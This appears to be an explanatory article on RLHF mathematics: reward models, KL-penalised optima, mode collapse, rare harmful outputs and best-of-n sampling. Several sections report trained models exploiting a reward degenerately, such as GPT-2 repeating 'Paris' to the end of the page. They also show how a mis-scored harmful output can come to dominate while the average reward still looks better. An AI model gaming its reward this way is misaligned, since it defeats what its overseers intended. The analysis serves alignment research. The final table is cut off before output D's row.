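# Maximising expected reward and characterising the full output distribution in reinforcement learning from human feedback

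## How a language model is trained against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on average. Researchers applied the method to Atari games in 2017 and to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described earlier that year. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI first trained the model to imitate roughly 10,000 example answers, then trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

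RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of correctness and is usually 1 or 0. Both kinds of training raise an average score, so theory for one often applies to the other.

### The model as a probability distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

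π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete output of T tokens, and π is the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Each answer a user receives is a random draw from π, so asking the same question again may produce a different answer. A setting called temperature sharpens the next-token probabilities when below 1 and flattens them when above 1. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

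Almost any particular long text is improbable, even an ordinary one. If every token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. A "rare output" therefore has to mean a rare kind of output, such as any answer that contains working instructions for a weapon. The probability of that kind is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that belong to it.

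Little can be learned about a model's output distribution from one answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it was sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge marked the answers, and even a small rate of false positives would inflate the figures for 10,000 samples, but the gap between the two measurements of the same model is still wide.

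### From human comparisons to a score

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale. The reward model turns such choices into a scale by means of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = e^{r(x, y₁)} / (e^{r(x, y₁)} + e^{r(x, y₂)}) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

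where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over the comparisons, where y_c is the answer the person chose and y_r is the answer they rejected. The loss falls as the chosen answer's reward increases relative to the rejected answer's.

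Only differences between scores matter in this formula, as Lambert stresses. Adding 50 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. The loss also flattens quickly, from about 0.007 when the chosen answer leads by five points to about 0.00005 when it leads by ten. If people reject a dangerous answer every time, training on their comparisons pushes its score clearly below the others, but does almost nothing to push it a hundred points below.

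Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, raises a related objection to the data, because a plain preference label records a narrow win and an overwhelming one in the same way. Some developers have tried to restore this information. Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2's reward model, which pushed the scores of two answers further apart when annotators had rated them far apart.

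### The training objective

Once the reward model exists, training fixes it in place and changes the policy. The quantity to raise is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's outputs, each weighted by its probability:

E[r] = E_{x∼D} [ Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) ]

D is the collection of training prompts. Here the prompt is the only state and the complete answer counts as a single action, whereas reinforcement learning normally involves long sequences of states and actions.

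This sum over all possible answers has too many terms to compute, so training algorithms estimate it from samples. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, the policy generates several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The update raises the log-probability of answers that score above a baseline, such as the average score of the other answers, and lowers it for answers that score below, in proportion to the difference. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a more elaborate algorithm, has the same objective but adds mechanisms to keep training stable.

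Left to itself, this procedure can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Lambert lists typical results, among them repeated text, abrupt switches of language and followable mathematical reasoning that ends in wildly incorrect answers. Most implementations therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

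KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree everywhere, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is not symmetric. For example, if P gives two possible outputs probabilities of 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.51 nats and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.37 nats. The values differ because each averages the log-ratio over samples from a different distribution.

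The full objective of RLHF subtracts this divergence, averaged over prompts and multiplied by a strength β, from the expected reward:

maximise E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples (the "reverse" direction), so an algorithm can apply the penalty to each answer separately by replacing the score r(x, y) with r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). If β is 0.1 and the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the reference model would, training deducts 0.1 × log 10, about 0.23, from that answer's score. An answer that the policy gives less often than the reference model does receives a small bonus. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) writes that β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the starting model, and observes that the penalty almost always reduces the reward somewhat. With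 the penalty, the objective also has an exact solution, which is a reweighted version of the reference model.

### Three distributions

Writers on RLHF use "the distribution" to mean several things. One is the policy, which is a distribution over outputs for a given prompt. Another is the distribution of those outputs' scores. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward of a sampled answer to each prompt as a random variable and defines a measure of risk on that variable.

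Rewards omit much of the information in a model's outputs. For example, a policy that always replies with the same good poem has the same reward distribution as one that spreads its probability over a thousand poems with that same score. One therefore cannot tell from the rewards alone whether the model has lost its variety.

Expected reward is an average over both prompts and outputs. A failure rate of 1% may mean that the model fails once in a hundred tries on every prompt, or that it fails every time on one prompt in a hundred. These cases need different remedies, and only repeated sampling on the same prompt can distinguish them. Angell and colleagues argue that most safety tests vary the prompts but draw only one or a few answers for each. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) separate the two sources of variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a prompt's elicitation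 probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. They then study how this probability varies across prompts, since much of the risk often lies in the few prompts where it is highest.

Dorka's "distributional" reward model returns a distribution of possible scores for a single answer, to represent disagreement among people. That distribution does not show how often the policy gives the answer.

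### Three meanings of "tail"

The word "tail" causes similar confusion. It can mean the kinds of output that a policy rarely produces. Many of these are harmless, and some are excellent, such as a correct proof that uses an uncommon method.

"Tail" can also mean the low-reward end of what the policy produces, the bad tail. Low-reward outputs may be common before any safety training. RLHF makes them less frequent, so they tend to be rare in a trained model, and much of the literature treats low probability and low reward as the same thing. But if the reward model misjudges an answer, a harmful output can get a good score. That output may be rare, but it is not in the low-reward tail, so a method that works only on low-reward outputs will miss it.

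The "tail" in the title of *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) refers to the outputs with the highest rewards. The reference model rarely produces these outputs, so there are few good examples of them for training the reward model, which may then fail to rank excellent answers above merely good ones.

### How an average can hide a rare failure

Suppose that a policy's answers score 0 on average, except for one kind of output that has a probability of one in a million and a reward of −100. Over a billion queries, this output would appear about 1,000 times, but it lowers the expected reward by only 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001. If the average score of all the other answers rose by 0.0001, it would offset this loss, and neither change would be visible on a training curve.

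Volumes of that order are realistic. Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the one-in-a-million output even once. Angell and colleagues calculate that, at a million queries a day, a failure with that probability happens once a day on average.

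Part of the trouble, as Liu and colleagues point out, is that very safe answers can offset harmful ones in an average, so constraints on average harm do little to prevent rare, severe cases. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes the same criticism of a widely used method, which limits a policy's expected cost but guarantees nothing about its worst outcomes.

An average can account for rare, severe harms if they are scored correctly. If the one-in-a-million output did a million points of harm and the reward model scored it accordingly, it would lower the expected reward by a full point, which is a significant penalty. But fitting a reward model to pairwise choices does little to produce such a score, because the loss is nearly flat once the gap between two outputs' scores reaches ten points. Separately, some people's values would rule out trading a severe harm against many small benefits,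 even if the scores were correct.

Two policies can have almost the same average reward but different probabilities of producing bad outputs. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained the small model DistilGPT2 on the single prompt "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They limited outputs to two tokens, which let them calculate exactly, rather than estimate, the total probability of outputs containing words from a list, mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning and a variant that seeks out low-reward outputs reached almost the same average reward, but the variant ended with a much lower probability of the listed words. Because the outputs were only two tokens long, the experiment doesn't show how large the difference would be in a commercial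 assistant.

Training any model this way raises two questions. The first is which outputs are selected by maximising expected reward. The second is what the full output distribution looks like after training, including its variety and the outputs that almost never appear.

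## What maximising expected reward selects, with and without a KL penalty

Suppose a language model can give only four answers to a prompt. The reference model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30%, C 9.99% and D 0.01%. The reward model scores A at 0, B at 1, C at 2 and D at −3, so D represents the rare, harmful output. The reference model's expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.0999 × 2 − 0.0001 × 3, or about 0.5. Real models have far more possible answers, but the same rules apply to them.

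### The optimum without a penalty

Expected reward is an average, so it cannot exceed the largest single reward. In the example, that is 2, the reward for C. Only a policy that always answers C reaches this maximum, because any probability on A, B or D lowers the average. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) states the general result that if one output has the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that output.

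The optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring output, however small its lead. If the reward model scored B at 1.99, only 0.01 below the best output, the optimal policy would still never give B, even though giving it half the time would lower expected reward by only 0.005. Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum would still be a single output even if the algorithm explored perfectly and the reward captured human preferences exactly. The best output can differ between prompts, but for any one prompt the optimal policy always gives the same output.

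If B and C tied for the highest score at 2, a policy could always answer B, always answer C, or mix them in any proportion, and its expected reward would still be 2. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this as a degeneracy of the objective, since infinitely many distributions reach the maximum and expected reward does not distinguish between them. For example, a policy that always gives the same correct proof has the same expected reward as one that varies its answer among a thousand correct proofs.

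How often answers tie for the highest reward depends on where the reward comes from. A learned reward model returns a number with many decimal places, so two different answers rarely get exactly the same reward, and the optimum is usually a single answer. A verifiable reward gives 1 to every correct answer, so ties are common. The objective then fixes only the total probability of correct answers, and the starting point and the training algorithm determine how that total divides among them.

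### The "Paris" experiment

An early experiment shows what training can do when many outputs tie for the highest reward. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, to write text containing a chosen word. The reward was 1 if the text contained the word and 0 otherwise. One such word, "Paris", appeared in about 5 of every 10,000 texts that GPT-2 wrote before this training.

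Plain REINFORCE, with no KL penalty, raised the reward to its maximum very early in training. Korbak and colleagues reproduced some samples from a model rewarded for mentioning "Paris" in a blog version of their paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. The model filled its texts with the word, even though a single mention in an ordinary sentence would have earned the same reward. Training on "Vampire" had the same effect. Most of the samples that Khalifa and colleagues printed for that word contain almost nothing but the word itself, and one such text came up 1,576 times in 10,000 draws.

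Repeating the word "Paris" to the end of the page is optimal under the reward, because it scores 1, the same as a sentence about a holiday in Paris. A likely reason for the repetition is that a language model uses the same weights at every position in a text. An update that makes the word more probable in one place therefore tends to make it more probable elsewhere, and the reward does not penalise the repetition.

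Khalifa and colleagues also tried a reward that breaks the ties. They multiplied the original reward by the probability that GPT-2 gave the text before this training, so that fluent text scored higher. They note that such a reward usually has its maximum at a single text. For "Vampire", the trained model produced the same passage from a trading card in all 10,000 samples. When the reward came from a classifier for very positive text, the model produced the same sentence thanking supporters of local journalism 10,000 times. The single-output optimum can therefore describe a trained model fairly well, but training does not always reach it. For the rarer word "amusing", the printed samples from this variant include ordinary sentences without the word.

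### Why common outputs pull ahead

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, but says nothing about the route. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the route for a simplified case. Their policy chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome i has an adjustable number zᵢ, its logit, and its probability is

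pᵢ = e^{zᵢ} / Σₖ e^{zₖ}

Training moves the logits in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, in steps small enough to treat as continuous. Write r̄ for the policy's current average reward. The slope of the expected reward with respect to zᵢ is

∂E[r]/∂zᵢ = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is just the difference between their logits, log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ. It therefore changes at the rate

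d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)

The update to each outcome equals its reward minus the average reward, multiplied by its current probability. The probability appears because the policy learns from its own samples, so an outcome that comes up ten times as often contributes ten times as much to the update. The change in the log-ratio therefore depends on the current probabilities as well as the rewards, and the probabilities can matter more, although the paper's abstract describes the change as linear in the difference in reward.

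In the four-answer example, the push on B at the start of training is 0.3 × 0.5005, about 0.15, and the push on C is 0.0999 × 1.5005, also about 0.15. C is better by a full point, but it is so much less common that its probability does not rise relative to B's at first. The push on A is about −0.30 and the push on D only −0.00035, so training pushes down A, a slightly below-average answer, more than 800 times as hard as D, the worst answer. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the fall in A initially makes D more likely. C eventually takes over, but the direct push on a rare output, whether good or bad, stays small until that output becomes more common or competing outputs disappear.

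When two outcomes have the same reward, the more probable one increases its lead. Suppose two equally rewarded correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has 0.5. The first correct answer gets a push of 0.15 and the second a push of 0.10. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01, the equation puts the correct answers at roughly 0.82 and 0.17.

Experiments with small problems agree with this. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a toy test in which the policy could choose among a limited set of outputs, three of them correct. Training with GRPO, a relative of REINFORCE that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, left most of the probability on the correct output that the policy had favoured at the start. Sinha and colleagues used a grid on which 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward at both. The policy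 trained with GRPO reached both goals early on, but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for varied behaviour. A similar imbalance can occur in text, where one answer may have many more possible wordings than another.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected reward, whatever the training algorithm. Their equation supports less than that. It holds for plain gradient ascent on logits, and another standard algorithm behaves differently. The natural policy gradient rescales each update to cancel the factor pᵢ, which leaves

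d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = rᵢ − rⱼ

Under this rule, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly with their difference in reward, so equally good outcomes keep their original ratio. If one outcome is uniquely best, its probability still approaches 1 in the long run. If several tie for best, their final probabilities depend on the algorithm.

### Deriving the optimum with a penalty

The KL penalty replaces the single-output optimum with a full distribution, which a few lines of algebra are enough to find. For one prompt, the objective is

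J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The two sums run over the same outputs with the same weights, so they combine into one. Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) [ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the three terms in the bracket form a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

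This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1 and so are not probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, solves the problem:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z · π*(y) into the logarithm gives the result:

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only the second term. The divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when π = π*, so π* is the objective's only maximum. The target distribution, π*, is the reference model's probability for each output multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

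The last equation also shows that raising the objective is equivalent to reducing the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target, π*. Dymetman's version of the proof makes explicit that this holds even when no setting of the network's weights reproduces π* exactly. Among the policies the network can represent, the one with the highest objective has the smallest reverse divergence from the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) adds that the gradients also agree, up to the constant β. RLHF with a KL penalty therefore already trains a model toward a particular distribution, even if nobody has written that distribution down. Korbak and colleagues interpret this training as a Bayesian update of the reference model, though others have criticised that interpretation.

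*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives the same formula by analysing how training proceeds over time. It models training with verifiable rewards as a natural policy gradient anchored to the starting model, and proves that the resulting policy is an "exponential tilt" of that model, meaning the starting model's probabilities multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled. Here the policy is a distribution over strategies for solving problems instead of over individual texts.

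Many textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking", meaning that a model trained with it settles on one peak of the target and ignores the others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this description suits models too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A flexible enough model can reach the target by minimising the divergence in either direction. If the target, π*, has only one peak, however, a perfectly trained model will too, so whether to expect varied answers depends on the shape of π*.

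### What decides the ratio between two outputs

Z, like the expected reward, has too many terms to compute. It cancels when one compares two outputs, which is how GX-Chen and colleagues analyse the target:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

The first term is the log ratio of the two outputs' probabilities under the reference model, and the second is their difference in reward divided by β. Adding a constant to every reward leaves that difference unchanged, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

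If the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities in the target distribution is exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). If their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward output is 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely, so the other output has almost no probability.

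The Bradley–Terry model predicts that when the rewards of two answers differ by 0.1, people will choose the better one 52.5% of the time, barely more often than chance. If both answers are equally likely under the reference model, the target at β = 1 would produce them in that same proportion. At β = 0.001, it would produce the higher-reward answer almost every time it produced one of the two. An error of 0.1 in the reward model would have just as large an effect.

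*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) simulates this shift. A learning algorithm chose among five actions with random rewards, starting from a reference policy that gave all five the same probability. Under a strong penalty, the learned policy stayed near the reference, and as the penalty weakened, it moved toward always taking the best action.

#### Equal rewards

When two outputs have the same reward, the second term of the ratio formula is zero and β drops out, so the target keeps the same ratio between them as the reference model. If the reference model gives one correct proof fifteen times as often as another, the target does too, whatever the strength of the penalty. Weakening the penalty to encourage exploration therefore doesn't make the less common proof more likely relative to the other. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025)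 proves a version of this for REINFORCE with a KL penalty. If training converges, equally good options end with their initial probabilities, rescaled to account for the worse options that have lost theirs.

The penalty thus removes the ambiguity that ties create. Dymetman illustrates this with five outputs that have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which the first three are correct. As β shrinks toward zero, the target approaches 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. This is the distribution obtained by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong answer. Of all the distributions that give only correct answers, it is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence. At exactly β = 0, every mixture of the three correct outputs, including this one, scores the same. Some recent methods for training reasoning models drop the penalty, and so lose this way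 of choosing among correct answers.

A very weak penalty creates little preference between policies either. In Dymetman's example, a policy that always gives the first output has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference model, compared with 0.7 nats for the filtered distribution. At β = 0.001, that difference changes the penalty by only 0.0016, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The optimum is unique, but a policy can be far from it and still score almost as high.

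GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model. They asked it for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Nearly every run learned the format. With KL penalties between 0.001 and 0.03, all the runs but one also collapsed to a single number, in most cases 1, which the model had favoured before training. The formula correctly predicts that training will not even out the two numbers, but it does not predict that the less likely one will disappear, let alone that some runs will settle on 2. Training evidently narrows the output further than its target requires, partly because of chance in sampling and the limits of what a network can represent.

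Khalifa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 with a KL penalty, with similar results. When the reward was for the word "Vampire", the penalised model wrote varied and readable sentences, many of them about vampire television series and games. When the reward came from the classifier for very positive text, two sentences accounted for about 80% of 10,000 samples. Every text that passed the classifier earned the same reward, so the target distribution would have kept the passing texts in GPT-2's original proportions.

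#### When reward and familiarity disagree

Often the reference model favours one output and the reward model another. The ratio formula gives the penalty strength at which the two outputs are equally likely:

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

Below this value of β, the output with the higher reward is more likely, and above it, the output with the higher reference probability is. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05, and a second group had a reward of 1.0 and log-probabilities of about −5.95. The crossover is therefore at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained policy favoured the first group at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10. Both groups have a substantial share of the probability only when β is near the crossover, and a real prompt has too many good answers for one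 value of β to balance them all. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards so that all sufficiently good outputs are equally likely in the target distribution.

### What happens to a rare output

The same rule determines D's target probability. At β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by e raised to the power of the reward gives 0.6 for A, 0.815 for B, 0.738 for C and 0.000005 for D. Dividing each by their total, 2.154, gives the target probabilities. The table shows these and the results at β = 0.5, along with the corresponding results for a reward model that mistakenly gives D a score of 8.

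| Output | Reference probability | Correct reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 | Target at β = 1, D scored 8 | Target at β = 0.5, D scored 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 27.9% | 7.3% | 24.5% | 0.07% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 37.9% | 26.8% | 33.3% | 0.25% |
| C | 9.99% | 2 | 34.3% | 65.9% | 30.1% | 0.61% |
| D | 0.01% | −3 | 0.0002% | 0.000003% | 12.2% | 99.1% |

With correct scores and β = 1, the target is more varied than either the reference model or the policy that always answers C. Its expected reward is 1.06 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.30 nats, so its objective is about 0.77. The policy that always answers C has an expected reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 2.30, so its objective is −0.30, lower than the untrained reference model's.

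The probability of D falls from 100 in a million to about 2 in a million, and at β = 0.5 it falls to 3 in 100 million. It never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive and a language model gives every possible text some probability. In principle, a penalised objective can therefore suppress a rare harmful output very strongly without removing it completely.

The mistaken score reverses this. D rises to about 12% at β = 1, roughly 1,200 times its reference probability, and at β = 0.5 it becomes almost the only answer the policy gives. With the same reference model and penalty, the objective can nearly eliminate a rare output or make it the usual one, depending on its score.

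Rarity offers some protection against such mistakes, but the protection grows slowly. An output with reference probability p needs a reward β · log(1/p) higher to become as likely as an output that the reference model gives almost all the time. At β = 1, that is 13.8 points for a one-in-a-million output and 20.7 points for a one-in-a-billion output. At β = 0.1, it is only 1.4 and 2.1 points, so making an output a thousand times rarer in the reference model raises the reward it needs by 0.7 points.

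The average reward might not reveal the damage, even when it is calculated from correct scores. At β = 1, the policy trained on the mistaken score has an expected reward of 1.91 according to the faulty reward model, but 0.57 with the correct score of −3 for D. That is still above the reference model's 0.50, because B and C have become more common at the expense of A. Someone who looked only at the true average would conclude that training had helped slightly, although the harmful answer had gone from one reply in 10,000 to about one in eight. At β = 0.5, the failure would be plain because the true average is −2.96.

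### Other penalties, other targets

The exponential form comes from the particular penalty that RLHF uses. Some training methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the target when such a bonus, of strength η, accompanies the KL penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^{β/(β+η)} · exp( r(y) / (β+η) )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. The exponent on π_ref is now less than 1, which brings the reference probabilities closer together. This helps uncommon answers, both good and bad. With β and η both at 0.5 and D correctly scored at −3, D's target probability is 0.011%, slightly higher than in the reference model. With β = 1 and no bonus, the rewards have the same weight, but D's probability falls to 0.0002%.

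One can also reverse the direction of the penalty and charge β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward divergence. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, some researchers have chosen this version in the hope of preserving variety, and some implementations may have estimated it by accident. When the reference model can produce every output, the target is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded outputs keep their reference ratio here too, but low rewards reduce an output's probability far less sharply than an exponential would. At β = 1, with correct scores, D falls only to about 19 in a million, compared with 2 in a million under the usual penalty.

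If the reward model mistakenly gives D a score of 8, D gets about 87% of the probability under the forward penalty at β = 1, compared with 12% under the usual penalty. The forward divergence is an average over the reference model's samples, and only one in 10,000 of those is D. The penalty therefore grows when the policy produces A, B and C less often, but the enormous increase in D itself barely affects it.

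## How keeping the best of several samples changes the distribution

Best-of-n sampling raises the reward of a model's answers without changing the model. The reference model generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. Each reply takes about n times as much computation, so some developers, including Meta for Llama 2, train a model to imitate the selected answers instead.

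The selected answer is still a random draw, but its distribution differs from the reference model's. A misjudged rare output affects this distribution much less than it affects the optimal distribution under a KL penalty.

### Deriving the distribution from ranks

Let F(y) be the probability that a single answer from the reference model scores no higher than y. The best of n answers scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. It scores strictly lower than y with probability (F(y) − π_ref(y))ⁿ, if no two outputs share a score. The probability that best-of-n returns y is the difference:

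π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − (F(y) − π_ref(y))ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and build most of their results on it. The formula depends on the scores only through F, so only their order matters. Multiplying every reward by ten, or raising the top score from 2 to 2,000, leaves the output distribution unchanged.

In the four-answer example, if the scores are correct, C ranks highest and B second. Reference samples score below C 90.01% of the time, so best-of-16 returns C with probability 1 − 0.9001¹⁶, or 81.4%. It returns B 18.5% of the time and A 0.03% of the time.

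If outputs tie and the algorithm chooses among them at random, the formula gives the total probability of the tied group, and outputs within the group keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference model. With a verifiable reward, best-of-n therefore approaches the reference distribution restricted to correct answers as n grows. The KL-penalised target approaches the same distribution as β shrinks to zero.

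A single long text has a tiny probability, so the formula simplifies to about n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ times the reference probability. With n = 16, an output at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 83rd percentile stays about as likely as before, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

### The KL divergence and its correction

The same multiplier gives the KL divergence from the reference model. Write u for an answer's rank, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Reference samples have ranks spread evenly over this range, and the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier:

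KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u under this density is −1/n. At n = 16 the result is 1.84 nats, and at n = 1,000 it is 5.91. Researchers used this expression for years as if it were exact.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are that output, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The better output starts at 50%, so its probability can at most double. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

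The derivation treats ranks as continuous, which fails when n draws are likely to repeat an output. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for long, varied texts and moderate n. For short factual answers, the formula can be badly wrong. Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at n ≈ 20 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model given prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" In the four-answer example, the true divergence at n = 16 is 1.62 nats. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n was from the reference model.

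### The win rate

The win rate is the chance that a policy's answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the reference model, with ties counted as half. Comparing best-of-n with the reference model takes n + 1 draws from the reference model, one of which is the opponent. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties can only lower best-of-n's win rate. In the two-output example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because the reference model also gives the better answer half the time.

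Combining the two formulas removes n and relates the win rate w directly to the divergence:

KL = log( w / (1 − w) ) + 1/w − 2

As the win rate nears 100%, small gains require large increases in KL divergence. Going from n = 16 to n = 1,000 raises the win rate from 94.1% to 99.9% but more than triples the divergence. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that this curve of win rate against divergence gives the highest win rate best-of-n can reach at any given divergence.

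These win rates use the same reward model that selected the answers. People may prefer the selected answers less often.

### No output becomes more than n times likelier

Best-of-n can return an output only if the reference model produces it in one of the n draws. The probability of that is at most n times the output's reference probability, so

π_n(y) ≤ n · π_ref(y)

for every output, whatever its score. The same argument covers any kind of output. If the reference model gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million replies, best-of-16 gives it at most 16 times in a million. The limit holds for every rule that returns one of n draws, including the rule in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which chooses among the n at random but favours high rewards.

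The KL-penalised target has no comparable limit, because its multiplier is an exponential of the score. With D mistakenly scored at 8, the target at β = 1 gave it about 12% of the probability, at a KL divergence of about 1.0 nat. Best-of-16 returns D with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, only about 0.16%, at about 1.6 nats. Lowering β to 0.92 brings the target to the same divergence as best-of-16 and raises D to about 20%. All four altered distributions in this table are about 1.62 nats from the reference model:

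| Output | Reference | Best-of-16, correct scores | KL-penalised target, correct scores (β = 0.35) | Best-of-16, D scored 8 | KL-penalised target, D scored 8 (β = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.03% | 1.7% | 0.03% | 20.3% |
| B | 30% | 18.5% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 30.1% |
| C | 9.99% | 81.4% | 83.8% | 81.3% | 29.6% |
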